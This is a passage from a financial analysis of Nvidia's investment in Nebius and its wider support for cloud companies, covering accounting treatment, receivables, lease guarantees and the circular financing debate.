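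Customer prepayments narrow the gap, and they grew much larger during the year. About 70% of the deals Nebius signed in the second quarter included an upfront payment, which covered 50–60% of the related capital expenditure. In the third quarter, contracts with prepayments made up over 90% of the value of new contracts, and the prepayments covered more than 100% of the related capital expenditure. If a customer pays the full cost of a project in advance, the project needs no equity from Nvidia or anyone else, so an investment by Nvidia cannot have induced it. However, these figures apply to new deals, and Nebius's accounts do not show how much of the prepaid money came from Microsoft or Meta under the older and larger contracts.

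Nebius auctioned Blackwell capacity in the second quarter, and the winning price was 15% above its previous record, according to Quartr. That suggests customers wanted the machines that Nvidia's money helped produce.

### How much depends on a few customers

Critics reply that the "outside customers" are mostly two companies, Microsoft and Meta. The firm parts of their contracts add up to about $32.4 billion, close to the $33.6 billion of contracted revenue that Nebius reported at the end of March. Nebius had already earned some of the $32.4 billion by then and may count the contracts a little differently, but the two companies probably accounted for the great majority of the total.

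Both companies have money of their own, and Microsoft's signed contract for $17.4 billion is good evidence that it wants the computing, so this concentration does not make the demand artificial. But Nebius still has to deliver on time, and it has already delayed some capacity in other companies' data centres, including later stages of its New Jersey project, until the first half of 2027. Nebius says the related customer contracts remain in force. When the contracts expire, it will also need new customers for its older chips, and most of its capacity could be left unused if both companies leave.

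Nebius has begun to sign other large customers. In the second quarter it closed four deals averaging more than $1 billion each. Its named customers that quarter included the AI developers Reflection and Cohere. It also signed large agreements with a US AI laboratory and a quantitative trading firm, according to The Energy Mag. By the end of September its contracted revenue had grown to $38.7 billion, even though it had earned about $1.6 billion since March.

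Nebius's contracted revenue grew more slowly than its announcements might suggest. The company reported more than $12 billion of new contracts since the start of the third quarter, but its contracted revenue rose by only $1.2 billion during that quarter, or about $2.2 billion before subtracting the revenue it earned that quarter. Most of the new contracts must therefore have come after September, or the accounts do not yet include them in full.

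More customers would make Nebius less dependent on Microsoft and Meta, but Nvidia has invested in two of the new ones, Reflection and Cohere. Part of the rent they pay Nebius may therefore be Nvidia's money, and their ability to renew depends on whether investors keep funding them. The trading firm is a better example of demand from outside the AI industry. In comments carried by Euronext after the second-quarter results, Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, agreed that demand was soaring but thought the bigger question was "how diversified and durable that demand proves to be beyond the AI industry itself".

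## How the sales and the stake appear in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia records its warrant for Nebius shares as an investment on its balance sheet and its chip sales to Nebius as revenue, like sales to any other customer. US accounting rules don't require Nvidia to subtract the investment from the revenue if it paid a fair price for the warrant.

### The warrant and the chips

Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of making its products. If Nebius spent $2 billion on Nvidia's chips, they would have cost Nvidia about $0.5 billion to make.

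| Event | Nvidia's cash | Nvidia's other assets | Nvidia's profit before tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia buys the warrant | −$2.0 billion | +$2.0 billion, investments | No change |
| Nebius buys and pays for the chips | +$2.0 billion | −$0.5 billion, inventory | +$1.5 billion, from revenue of $2.0 billion |
| Nebius's shares reach their 16 November price of $107.13 | No change | +$0.26 billion, investments | +$0.26 billion, other income |

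Nvidia's cash flow statement also records the two payments in different places, with the warrant purchase as an investing outflow and Nebius's payment for the chips as an operating inflow. Many investors judge a company by its free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus spending on equipment. That measure includes what Nebius pays Nvidia for chips but not what Nvidia paid for the warrant.

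Nvidia (2026) reported operating cash flow of $74.4 billion for the six months to 26 July 2026, and it spent $42.4 billion on equity securities across all its investments in the same period. If all of that money had come straight back as payment for chips, operating cash flow without it would have been $32 billion. The real effect is surely much smaller, because the companies that received the money also spend on staff, buildings and power, and would have bought some chips anyway.

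Nebius's purchases are hard to find in Nvidia's revenue. AI clouds often buy through server makers, which Nvidia counts as its direct customers, and Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters. A server in Nebius's New Jersey data centre could therefore appear as a sale to Taiwan. If 60% of Nebius's capital expenditure goes to Nvidia, Nebius accounted for roughly 4% of Nvidia's revenue in mid-2026, well below the 10% at which companies have to disclose a customer's share.

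### Gains on the Nebius stake

Nvidia revalues its stakes in listed companies every quarter and records the change in their value in other income, below operating income. Its July balance sheet included $10.8 billion of unregistered warrants and convertible preferred stock in public companies, almost certainly including the Nebius warrant.

The jump in Nebius's share price on the morning of the announcement gave Nvidia a paper gain of about $330 million on the warrant. By 21 July, a few days before Nvidia's quarter ended, the warrant was worth about $4.6 billion. The $2.6 billion gain was larger than the gross profit on $2 billion of chips and about 11% of Nvidia's equity gains in that half-year.

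Most of it had gone by 16 November, when the warrant was worth about $2.26 billion. Nebius's shares were at roughly $155 just before the company reported its third-quarter results. If the price was similar when Nvidia's own third quarter ended on 25 October, and stays near $107 until late January, Nvidia will report a loss of about $1 billion on the warrant in its fourth quarter.

These swings affect net income and earnings per share under GAAP, the standard US accounting rules, but not revenue, gross profit or operating income. Nvidia also publishes adjusted, or non-GAAP, figures that exclude them. Since the start of fiscal 2027, Nvidia has counted share-based pay in both sets of figures, so most of the remaining difference between them comes from equity gains.

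| Quarter ending | Operating income, $ billion | Net income, $ billion | Earnings per share | Adjusted earnings per share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 April 2026 | 53.5 | 58.3 | $2.39 | $1.87 |
| 26 July 2026 | 63.7 | 59.7 | $2.46 | $2.22 |
| 25 October 2026 | 77.5 | 65.3 | $2.70 | $2.68 |

Equity gains of $15.9 billion made Nvidia's April quarter look unusually good. The gains fell to $7.8 billion in the July quarter, so net income grew only 2% between the two quarters, while adjusted net income grew 18%. By the October quarter, adjusted and unadjusted earnings per share were almost equal. Readers concerned that Nvidia's stakes inflate its profits can look at operating income, which avoids most of the problem but still includes the profit on chips sold to the companies Nvidia funds.

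### When a payment to a customer reduces revenue

A seller could inflate its revenue by giving customers money to spend on its products. The US revenue standard, ASC 606, deals with this by treating a payment to a customer as a discount. If a supplier sells a server for $100 and pays the buyer $10, it records $90 in revenue.

The exception is a payment for something distinct that the customer provides, such as advertising or computing time. The seller records the payment as an ordinary purchase, up to the fair value of what it receives, and deducts any excess from revenue. If the $10 bought advertising worth $6, revenue would be $96. A seller that cannot reasonably estimate the fair value has to deduct the whole payment.

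Accountants apply similar reasoning when a supplier buys shares in a customer. A supplier that pays $10 for shares worth $10 has swapped one asset for another and given no discount on its products. If it pays $10 for shares worth $6, the extra $4 looks like a rebate.

Nvidia paid slightly less than the market price for the Nebius warrant, so by that measure it had no overpayment to deduct from revenue. Arguably, the limits on selling the warrant made it worth less than ordinary shares. If those limits justified a 10% discount to the previous close, the fair price would have been about $86.76 a share, and Nvidia, which paid $94.94, would have overpaid by $172 million in total. Deducting all of that would have reduced its revenue for the quarter by only 0.2%.

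The rule therefore does little to settle the argument about circular financing. It tests whether Nvidia paid too much for the shares. Nvidia could pay a fair price for shares in a company that would have bought no chips without the investment, and all the resulting sales would still count as revenue.

The price of Nvidia's stake in Nebius can be checked against shares that trade every day. It is harder to check the price when Nvidia promises to rent computing from a cloud company that buys its chips, because a six-year contract for thousands of GPUs has no public price. If Nvidia agreed to pay more than the computing was worth, it should subtract the excess from its chip revenue, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had done so.

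### The share rights from IREN

IREN, a bitcoin miner that became a neocloud, gave Nvidia rights to its shares on a different basis. It reportedly recorded those rights as part of the cost of the machines it was buying, which ties the rights directly to the chip order. For example, a buyer that gives $100 million in cash and share rights worth $5 million has in effect paid $105 million for its machines.

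Nvidia's filing for the July quarter is consistent with this account, although Nvidia does not name the companies in the relevant note. During the quarter, it received warrants to buy shares in public companies, with terms of three to five years, and valued them at $824 million at quarter-end. It recorded them in other assets and deferred most of the corresponding benefit, so little of their initial value entered profit immediately. Nvidia records later changes in their value in other income, as it does for the Nebius warrant.

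These appear to be ordinary warrants, unlike the prefunded Nebius warrant. Their notional value is $4.8 billion, presumably what Nvidia would pay to exercise all of them. Their value when Nvidia received them is more like a payment from the customer than an investment in it. If Nvidia received them for selling chips, the deferred benefit could eventually increase its revenue. It might instead have received them for other support, and the reason is unclear from the note.

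### The dispute over Nvidia's accounts

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, began criticising Nvidia publicly in November 2025. He argued that Nvidia's share-based pay cost shareholders far more than they realised, that its customers were spreading the cost of their chips over too many years, and that suppliers were funding much of the demand. A widely shared online article that month cited slow payments and growing inventories in comparing Nvidia with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debt in outside partnerships.

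Nvidia answered both in a memo to Wall Street analysts, which Barron's reported. Burry replied that he was comparing Nvidia with Cisco, a network equipment maker whose shares collapsed after the dot-com boom, not with Enron. Readers can check several of the claims against Nvidia's later accounts.

In the memo, Nvidia rejected the comparison with Lucent, a telecoms equipment maker known for its vendor financing. Nvidia argued that customers with vendor financing take years to pay, whereas its own customers took 53 days on average. Its finance chief gave the same figure in commentary for that quarter, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces. The average fell over the next two quarters and then rose sharply.

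| Quarter ending | Unpaid customer bills, $ billion | Revenue, $ billion | Average days to collect | Inventories, $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 33.4 | 57.0 | 53 | 19.8 |
| January 2026 | 38.5 | 68.1 | 51 | 21.4 |
| April 2026 | 40.7 | 81.6 | 45 | 25.8 |
| July 2026 | 63.1 | 96.2 | 60 | 31.6 |

If Nvidia had collected payments as quickly as in April, July's sales would have left about $48 billion unpaid, so slower collection added roughly $15 billion. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) attributes the rise to longer payment terms, which he thinks Nvidia offered to fund buyers outside the hyperscalers. Nvidia states in its filing for July that payment is generally due shortly after delivery, but that it gives some investment-grade customers between 90 days and a year to pay, to help them with large data centres.

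Giving customers a year's credit is vendor financing even in the narrow sense, and it weakens Nvidia's defence, though it still falls far short of the loans made during the telecoms boom. The longer terms are for investment-grade customers, which are financially strong. Most neoclouds don't have that rating, so the terms probably help large, established companies more than Nebius.

Five direct customers owed 70% of Nvidia's unpaid bills in July, or about $44 billion. Only one direct customer accounted for 10% or more of the quarter's revenue, at 16%, so the five together accounted for less than 56%. Their unpaid bills equal at least about 75 days of sales to them, compared with at most about 41 days for all other customers. The five may have longer payment terms, or they may have received most of their chips late in the quarter. Either would explain the difference without any late payments.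 Nvidia gives no figure for overdue bills in its note on receivables.

Critics saw Nvidia's growing stock of chips as a sign of weak demand. Nvidia replied that it was stocking up for products that customers had ordered or were about to order. Inventories have since risen by about 60%, but so have sales. Inventories equaled about 119 days of production costs in both October 2025 and July 2026.

The mix of inventory supports Nvidia's side. Between January and July 2026, raw materials tripled to $11.3 billion, while finished goods fell from $8.8 billion to $6.9 billion. A company with too few buyers would normally accumulate finished products. Nvidia is instead taking the risk that customers won't later want the chips it has stocked parts for. Its supply commitments also grew from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B,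 up 103% YoY* (2026).

**Investments in customers.** Nvidia's memo described its strategic investments as a small fraction of its revenue, which was reasonable in 2025 but is no longer true. Nvidia spent $1.2 billion on equity securities in the first half of fiscal 2026, or 1.4% of revenue, and $42.4 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, or 24%. Its equity investments grew from about $40 billion to $99 billion between January and July 2026, partly because they rose in value. Not all of these companies buy Nvidia's chips, but Burry's argument about supplier funding is much stronger now than when he made it.

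Nvidia said that, unlike Enron, it did not use special purpose entities to hide debt and inflate revenue. Its July filing includes $3.3 billion of investments in companies that finance infrastructure. Some of these are variable interest entities, which an investor may control without owning a majority of the votes. US regulators tightened the accounting rules for such entities after Enron. Nvidia has concluded that it doesn't control them, so it leaves their assets and debts off its own balance sheet. But it discloses that they could cost it up to $4.7 billion, and it also lists its guarantees for customers' data centres. Enron's investors had no comparable warning. These disclosures make the Enron comparison look weak, although they don't reduce the risk itself.

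**Share-based pay.** Burry claimed that Nvidia had spent $112.5 billion on buybacks since 2018 and that new shares for employees had cancelled out the benefit. Nvidia put the figure at $91 billion and said he had wrongly added taxes on employees' share awards. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia bought back 203 million shares and issued a net 46 million, mostly to employees. The new shares offset nearly a quarter of the buyback, which is a real cost to shareholders but far less than Burry claimed. Nvidia has also decided to count share-based pay as an expense in its adjusted profit, which answers part of his complaint.

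Burry thought the largest cloud companies overstated their profits by spreading the cost of chips over five or six years when the chips would be useful for only two or three. Nvidia replied that customers depreciate the chips over four to six years based on experience, and that its A100 chips from 2020 were still in heavy use. Readers can't settle this from Nvidia's accounts, because the depreciation appears in its customers' books.

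The New Indian Express reported in November that the SEC is investigating Nvidia's accounting (*Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, 2026). The inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges, and its focus is not publicly known. The report mentions questions about how Nvidia assigns sales to countries, but not its investments in customers.

### Why a customer ordered

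Nvidia's accounts are fairly good evidence that customers pay. If they did not, unpaid bills would keep growing, but even after July's increase those bills equalled only about two months of revenue. However, the accounts do not show whether the money Nebius pays Nvidia came from Meta, from lenders or from Nvidia itself.

In the July quarter, Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew 13% from the previous quarter, while its data centre sales to everyone else grew 25%. Tunguz treats this gap as a reason for Nvidia's financial support of customers. In the October quarter, sales to hyperscalers grew faster, by about 23% compared with 18% for the rest, based on figures from secwatch.observer. This makes it slightly harder to argue that supported customers were sustaining Nvidia's growth.

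But the second group mixes neoclouds with industrial companies, other businesses and governments, most of which may have received no support from Nvidia. Some of the group's growth also comes from hyperscalers that rent from neoclouds. A better test would compare Nvidia's sales to each company it supports with the amount of support. Even that comparison would not show which orders the companies would have placed without the support.

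## Nvidia's wider support for cloud companies

Nvidia has helped to finance at least six cloud companies, and its deal with Nebius was among the simplest. Nvidia bought a stake and offered engineering help. For other companies, it has also guaranteed rent or promised to buy computing capacity they can't sell to anyone else.

| Company | Date | Equity | Lease guarantee | Capacity commitment | What Nvidia received |
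| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave | September 2025 and January 2026 | $2 billion, January | Possible, no figure | $6.3 billion initially, September | Shares and a claim on unsold capacity |
| Nebius | March 2026 | $2 billion | None in the announced terms | None in the announced terms | Prefunded warrant |
| Nscale | From September 2025 | About $680 million announced | Up to $860.3 million | Not known | Shares and warrants |
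| Lambda | September 2025 | Amount not known | Not known | $1.5 billion to rent back GPUs | Shares and computing |
| IREN | 2026 | Rights to buy shares | Not known | Not known | The share rights |
| Firmus | June 2026 | Part of the last three funding rounds | Not known | Backstop for about $15 billion of servers | Shares and a cut of revenue |

Nvidia does not name the cloud companies in the notes on its guarantees and capacity commitments, so some of the six may have received more support than the table lists.

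CoreWeave has a longer history with Nvidia than Nebius does. *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026) traces it to an early equity investment and a $1.3 billion deal in which Nvidia rented back its own chips. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia would buy whatever capacity it could not sell to others until April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Nvidia then bought $2 billion of CoreWeave shares in January 2026, at $87.20 each. Six weeks later it invested the same amount in Nebius. CoreWeave and Nebius each announced plans for about 5 gigawatts by 2030. One difference is that CoreWeave and Nvidia also said Nvidia's financial strength would help CoreWeave obtain land, power and buildings, which could well mean lease guarantees.

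Under the March terms, Nvidia gave Nebius no guarantee and did not commit to buying its capacity. Nebius had less need of such a commitment because Meta, a customer with a large business of its own, has agreed to buy up to $15 billion of capacity that Nebius cannot sell elsewhere. CoreWeave got similar protection from Nvidia, its chip supplier.

Nvidia's arrangement with Lambda, an American neocloud, looks more circular than either. The technology news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Nvidia would rent about 18,000 of its own GPUs back from Lambda for $1.5 billion. Nvidia may have real work for these machines, since in July 2026 it had $29 billion of cloud service commitments to support research on its own AI models and self-driving software, separate from its commitments to help cloud companies. But it could also have kept the chips and run them itself.

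### Promising to buy unsold computing

Nvidia had a further $36 billion of commitments in July 2026 under what it calls AI cloud agreements. These appear to be the backstops that SemiAnalysis describes. They accompany the cloud company's purchase of Nvidia equipment, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as outside customers or its own researchers use the capacity.

Suppose Nvidia commits to pay $2 an hour for each GPU. If the market price is $3, the cloud company rents the GPU to an outside customer and may owe Nvidia a share of the revenue. If the market price falls to $1.50, the cloud company rents it to Nvidia for $2, 50 cents above the market price. A lender can count on each GPU earning at least $2 an hour as long as the cloud company keeps its machines running.

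These agreements come closer to Capacity's narrower definition of circular financing than the Nebius stake does, because the same arrangement covers both the chip purchase and Nvidia's support. The payments would be spread over several years. Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* (2026) lists none for the rest of fiscal 2027, $6 billion for fiscal 2028 and, in each of the three years after that, at most $8 billion, which Nvidia earned in operating income about every ten days in the October quarter.

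In June 2026 Nvidia agreed to backstop a purchase of server racks by Firmus, an Australian neocloud. The racks would cost an estimated $15 billion and hold at least 170,000 Nvidia GPUs. Firmus then tried to list its shares in Australia. Dina, in *Huang: neocloud demand is 'off the charts'* (2026), reports that it sought as much as $5.5 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion, and withdrew in October after struggling to attract global investors. Nvidia was soon discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars in the company.

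Nvidia's support probably makes possible a larger share of Firmus's chip orders than of Nebius's. Investors were willing to lend Nebius billions before and after Nvidia took its stake, but they turned Firmus down. They may have objected only to the price. John Pearce, the investment chief of a large Australian pension fund, said that Firmus had a compelling story but not a compelling valuation.

### How Nvidia's guarantee for Nscale works

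Nvidia promised to cover up to $860.3 million of the lease obligations of Nscale, a British neocloud, for a data centre site in Texas if Nscale defaults. It did so because the landlord and any bank that lends to the landlord need to know that the rent will be paid for years, and Nscale is too young to offer much reassurance by itself.

In return, Nvidia received warrants to buy Nscale shares. The most Nvidia could owe falls with each rent payment Nscale makes, until the guarantee ends. If Nscale stops paying, the landlord can claim the missing rent from Nvidia, up to the remaining cap.

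Nvidia's filing for the October 2025 quarter described an $860 million guarantee of a data centre lease for an unnamed partner, almost certainly Nscale. The partner had placed $470 million in escrow, where a third party holds it in case of a default, which reduces Nvidia's potential loss. The partner had also already agreed to sell the data centre's capacity. The guarantee would shrink over five years as the partner made lease payments.

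If Nscale defaulted immediately and the escrow money covered the first losses, Nvidia would owe at most about $390 million. If the guarantee's cap falls evenly, it will be $516 million after two years, and a default then would cost Nvidia at most about $46 million if the escrow was still untouched. Nvidia would lose less if the landlord found another tenant.

The guarantee protects the landlord but does not cover everyone who lends to Nscale. Nvidia describes its promises as covering "land, power, and shell" (the shell is the data centre building without its computers). A bank that lent Nscale money for GPUs would have no claim on Nvidia under the lease guarantee. The bank would still benefit indirectly, because GPUs are useless as security without a building or electricity.

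By July 2026 Nvidia had guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of such leases for AI cloud companies, with payments running over five to seven years. The companies had placed $712 million in escrow, about a fifth of the maximum. Nvidia records these guarantees at fair value, roughly what it would have to pay someone else to take them over. It judged that value to be insignificant, which means it thinks it will probably pay very little.

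### The guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio site

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments for data centres in Pike County, Ohio. The developer SB Energy will build them in nine phases and lease them to an affiliate of OpenAI. The data centres' computers will draw about 4.25 gigawatts. Although OpenAI is not a cloud company, this guarantee is thirty times as large as the total of the cloud guarantees reported in July.

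None of the $105 billion was at risk on the day Nvidia signed. The nine phases average $11.7 billion each, and each phase's guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins. Nvidia expects to complete the first phase in fiscal 2029, which starts in early 2028. Each lease lasts 20 years, and the guaranteed amount should decline over that time. Nvidia covers only defined parts of the rent and power payments, not the full cost of the site. OpenAI can end the guarantees early by obtaining a satisfactory credit rating.

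If OpenAI defaults and Nvidia pays, OpenAI has to reimburse Nvidia. This obligation would be worth something if OpenAI had missed payments because of a dispute or a temporary cash shortage, but much less if OpenAI had run out of money, since Nvidia would then be one of many creditors waiting for payment.

In exchange for the guarantee, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. The exclusivity matters because OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, and to develop its own with Broadcom. It covers one very large site and does not oblige OpenAI to buy a particular number of chips.

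At the $35 billion per gigawatt that Huang gave in August 2025, filling the site once would bring Nvidia roughly $150 billion of revenue. At a 75% gross margin, that would be about $112 billion of gross profit, slightly more than the whole guarantee. The chips would also need replacing several times over a 20-year lease. Nvidia can therefore expect to gain much more than it could lose, provided OpenAI fills the site. The guarantee is less attractive if OpenAI would have bought the same chips for another site, because Nvidia would then have taken on the risk without gaining any sales.

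Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts as the site grows. At the same rate per gigawatt, that would add about $94 billion to its maximum exposure.

Nvidia has already paid or committed cash for its separate $30 billion stake in OpenAI, which gives it a share of OpenAI's future profits. Anything that stopped OpenAI from paying rent would also reduce the value of its shares, so Nvidia would lose money on the stake and the guarantee at the same time. Parekh notes that Nvidia also owns shares in SB Energy. Nvidia therefore owns part of both the landlord, SB Energy, and the tenant, OpenAI, while guaranteeing the rent and supplying the equipment.

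Fortune (2026) reports that in August Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and since November also its interim chief executive, acknowledged that some people would call this support circular financing. She replied that the leading AI labs' usage and customer numbers are growing fast, and that only a shortage of computing limits their growth. She also told analysts that the risk was limited because Nvidia could move chips to other customers and its commitments would not all fall due at once. Both points are reasonable if one customer fails, but moving the chips would be much harder if many customers wanted fewer chips.

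### What the $170 billion includes

The Information reported in October 2026 that Nvidia had put more than $170 billion at risk to support AI cloud providers, known as neoclouds. The total included more than $7 billion that Nvidia had invested or agreed to invest in them and as much as $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments. Four amounts in Nvidia's filing for the July quarter add up to exactly $164.5 billion, so The Information almost certainly used those.

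| Support at July 2026 | Maximum, $ billion | For whom | Cash paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guarantees for the Ohio leases, signed in August | 105.0 | OpenAI | None |
| Capacity commitments | 36.0 | AI cloud companies | None due before fiscal 2028 |
| Data centre leases that Nvidia expects to pass on | 20.0 | Unnamed third parties | None due before fiscal 2029 |
| Lease guarantees | 3.5 | AI cloud companies | None |
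| Direct investments, made or agreed | 7.0 | AI cloud companies | Part of the total |
| Total | 171.5 | | |

More than 60% of the total is for OpenAI, which rents computing power rather than providing it. Only $46.5 billion clearly supports AI cloud companies. The $20 billion of leases could add to this, because they are for data centres that Nvidia expects to reassign to other companies, some of which could be neoclouds. Dina describes the total as support for neoclouds "and other large customers", which is more accurate than the headline.

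The total also combines money that Nvidia has spent with money that it would owe only if something went wrong. Only the $7 billion in direct investments includes cash already paid, and part of that $7 billion is still only promised. Nvidia would have to pay the full $105 billion only if OpenAI defaulted very early on every phase of a site that does not yet exist.

The count excludes the $29 billion of computing that Nvidia has agreed to rent for its own research, although some of that computing may come from neoclouds it backs. It also does not seem to include a $500 billion financing framework that, according to Parekh, Nvidia has set up with the investment firm Blackstone and others to help lenders treat GPUs as an asset like aircraft or shipping containers. The $500 billion is presumably money that other investors might lend, so adding it to Nvidia's own exposure would be a mistake.

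The Wall Street Journal used a different measure in November, counting 293 deals and a portfolio worth more than $100 billion. A count of deals gives a small investment in a startup the same weight as the $30 billion stake in OpenAI. The portfolio figure is close to the $99 billion of equity investments in Nvidia's July accounts, made up of $47.7 billion in listed companies and $51.2 billion in private companies and infrastructure financiers. Because the figure is the value of shares Nvidia owns, it includes gains on them but leaves out guarantees and capacity commitments.

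Neoclouds received only a small part of the money Nvidia invested in that portfolio. Nvidia probably bought its stakes in CoreWeave and Nebius, at $2 billion each, in the first half of fiscal 2027, since it announced the CoreWeave purchase the day after fiscal 2026 ended. Together they would make up about 9% of the $42.4 billion that Nvidia spent on equity in those six months. Nvidia added $31 billion of stakes in private companies in the same period, and OpenAI probably accounts for much of that.

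Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* gives an even larger total, which matches the sum of all future commitments and guarantees in the July filing. Nvidia expects to pay more than half of it, $279 billion, to its own suppliers for memory, manufacturing and other needs. The headline wrongly calls these commitments guarantees. They expose Nvidia to a fall in demand but do not finance any of its customers.

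In the October quarter, Nvidia's guarantees rose by $9.5 billion to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio guarantee still accounted for $105 billion, so guarantees for customers other than OpenAI nearly quadrupled, from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. If Nvidia's capacity commitments and other leases stayed at their July level, The Information's total would now be about $181 billion.

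Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). This is mildly reassuring about the older guarantees, but it is no evidence about the Ohio guarantee, because OpenAI does not yet owe rent there.

### Why Nvidia supports smaller cloud companies

Nvidia's biggest customers are becoming its competitors. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta buy its GPUs while designing their own AI chips, and Nvidia may lose sales whenever they move workloads to those chips. Parekh argues that this is why Huang built up neoclouds and governments as alternative customers. Neoclouds do not usually have the money or engineers to design a chip, so they are likely to remain customers.

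Nvidia's sales fit this explanation. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data centre products in the October quarter, and other customers bought $47.5 billion. Those other customers' purchases had nearly tripled in a year, based on growth figures from secwatch.observer, and their share of data centre revenue had risen from just under a third to 44%. Nvidia is less dependent on hyperscalers than it was, although some of that growth would have happened without its support.

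Nvidia is less independent of hyperscalers than these figures suggest, because hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds. Nvidia still gains something when they do. Microsoft can fill its own data centres with chips it designed, but the machines it rents from Nebius contain Nvidia's chips.

A second motive is to help customers secure the buildings and electricity they need to install chips. Nvidia calls this a critical phase of building AI infrastructure and, according to Parekh, has a team that helps neoclouds find sites with available power. A neocloud that cannot sign a lease cannot take delivery of chips, and a guarantee is a cheap way for Nvidia to remove this obstacle.

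Nvidia may also think these companies are good investments, and the two motives are hard to separate. An ordinary investor in Nebius makes money only if the shares rise or pay dividends. Nvidia also profits from any extra chips that Nebius buys, so it can afford investments that others would reject.

### How much revenue comes from supported buyers

Nvidia does not publish its sales to the companies it supports. Data centre customers other than hyperscalers accounted for $47.5 billion, or 41%, of its total revenue in the October quarter. If Nvidia counts all the neoclouds it supports in that group, its sales to them cannot exceed this amount and must be well below it, because the group includes many customers that Nvidia has not supported.

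The spending of the cloud companies Nvidia supports allows a rough estimate of its sales to them. In February 2026, CoreWeave planned $30–35 billion of capital expenditure for the year, or about $8 billion a quarter. Nebius spent $7.3 billion in the third quarter. If 60% of this spending went to Nvidia, the two companies together bought about $9.3 billion of its products in a quarter, equal to 8% of Nvidia's October-quarter revenue.

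Firmus's $15 billion of servers would add a little under $2 billion a quarter if they arrived over two years. Spending by Nscale, Lambda and IREN is harder to estimate, but a combined $1–6 billion a quarter seems plausible. On these assumptions, the six companies account for roughly 10–15% of Nvidia's revenue. That range could be wrong, because CoreWeave may have changed its plans since February and deliveries are rarely spread evenly.

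The share would be higher if it included AI labs. Nvidia owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and both rent much of their computing from hyperscalers, which buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia counts those purchases as hyperscale revenue, even though a company it funds is the final user. No public figures show how much of that revenue they represent.

Nvidia's revenue from the companies it supports is also much larger than the revenue its support created. For Nebius, the most plausible estimate is that the support induced orders worth only about 6% of what the company would pay Nvidia in 2026. The proportion is probably higher for Firmus, whose backstop covers about $15 billion of equipment and whose share sale failed. For CoreWeave, it may have fallen over time, because Huang said in October that the company would not need another backstop.

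## How analysts and investors judged the deal

Nebius's shares rose by about 15% on 11 March 2026, when Nvidia announced its $2 billion investment. Nine of the 11 analysts tracked by MarketBeat recommended buying the shares, and the consensus price target was nearly 30% above the market price. News reports were more wary, and some pointed out that Nvidia was again funding a company that buys its chips.

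### Reactions in March 2026

Nebius's shares rose more than 10% before the market opened, according to Bajwa's Reuters report, *Nvidia to invest $2 billion in neocloud Nebius* (2026). Bloomberg reported that the gain had peaked at 18% and settled at 15% by late morning. Bajwa wrote that Nvidia's investments in its own customers were "raising concerns about circular deals", but did not name anyone who was concerned. In January, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) called the CoreWeave investment the latest of the circular deals that had lifted AI companies' valuations and fed fears of a bubble.

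On the day of the announcement, Khan (2026), in *How Nvidia's $2 billion investment may 'backfire' on Nebius stock*, warned investors that Nvidia's investment could be a bad sign. The stock analyst Uttam Dey disagreed that month, repeating a "Strong Buy" rating. According to iTiger's *How Nebius Attracted Major Investments from Tech Giants*, Dey saw the investment as a sign of confidence in Nebius and possibly as a hedge by Nvidia.

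Khan thought Nebius was expensive at 45 times sales, a multiple that roughly matches its market value before the announcement divided by its 2025 revenue. Dey thought it had room to rise at about ten times the revenue expected for 2026. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about whether Nebius could increase its revenue about sixfold in a year.

### Whether the stake was a subsidy

Khan calls the investment a "subsidy", arguing that Nvidia is paying to place its chips outside the hyperscalers and that the resulting "synthetic demand loop" hides actual customer demand. Khan also equates such deals with round-tripping, which goes too far because Nebius gets working machines.

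The most common reply to the concern about circular financing is that Nvidia's investments are too small to matter. Nvidia's partners were making this argument before the Nebius deal. In January 2026 CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, called the circular financing story "ridiculous" and Nvidia's stake "de minimis" (Mishra, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Calls Nvidia Circular Financing Claims 'Ridiculous'*). He thought the stake was far too small to prop up a company worth $42 billion. Two weeks later Nvidia put another $2 billion into CoreWeave. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC that Nvidia was "investing a small percentage of the amount that ultimately has to be provided" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

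Both men were defending their own companies, but their arithmetic is right. SiliconANGLE cites a Barron's estimate that CoreWeave's planned 5 gigawatts of capacity would cost more than $250 billion, so Nvidia's $2 billion would cover less than 1% of that. The proportion is about the same for Nebius.

"Subsidy" seems too strong a word for the Nebius stake, because Nvidia paid close to the market price and other investors gave Nebius several times as much within months. The stake's small size relative to the cost by 2030 is a weaker argument against Khan, because almost any early investment looks small beside costs spread over several years, and early equity makes later borrowing easier. Khan is probably right, though, about why Nvidia wanted Nebius to grow.

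### The case for an ordinary investment

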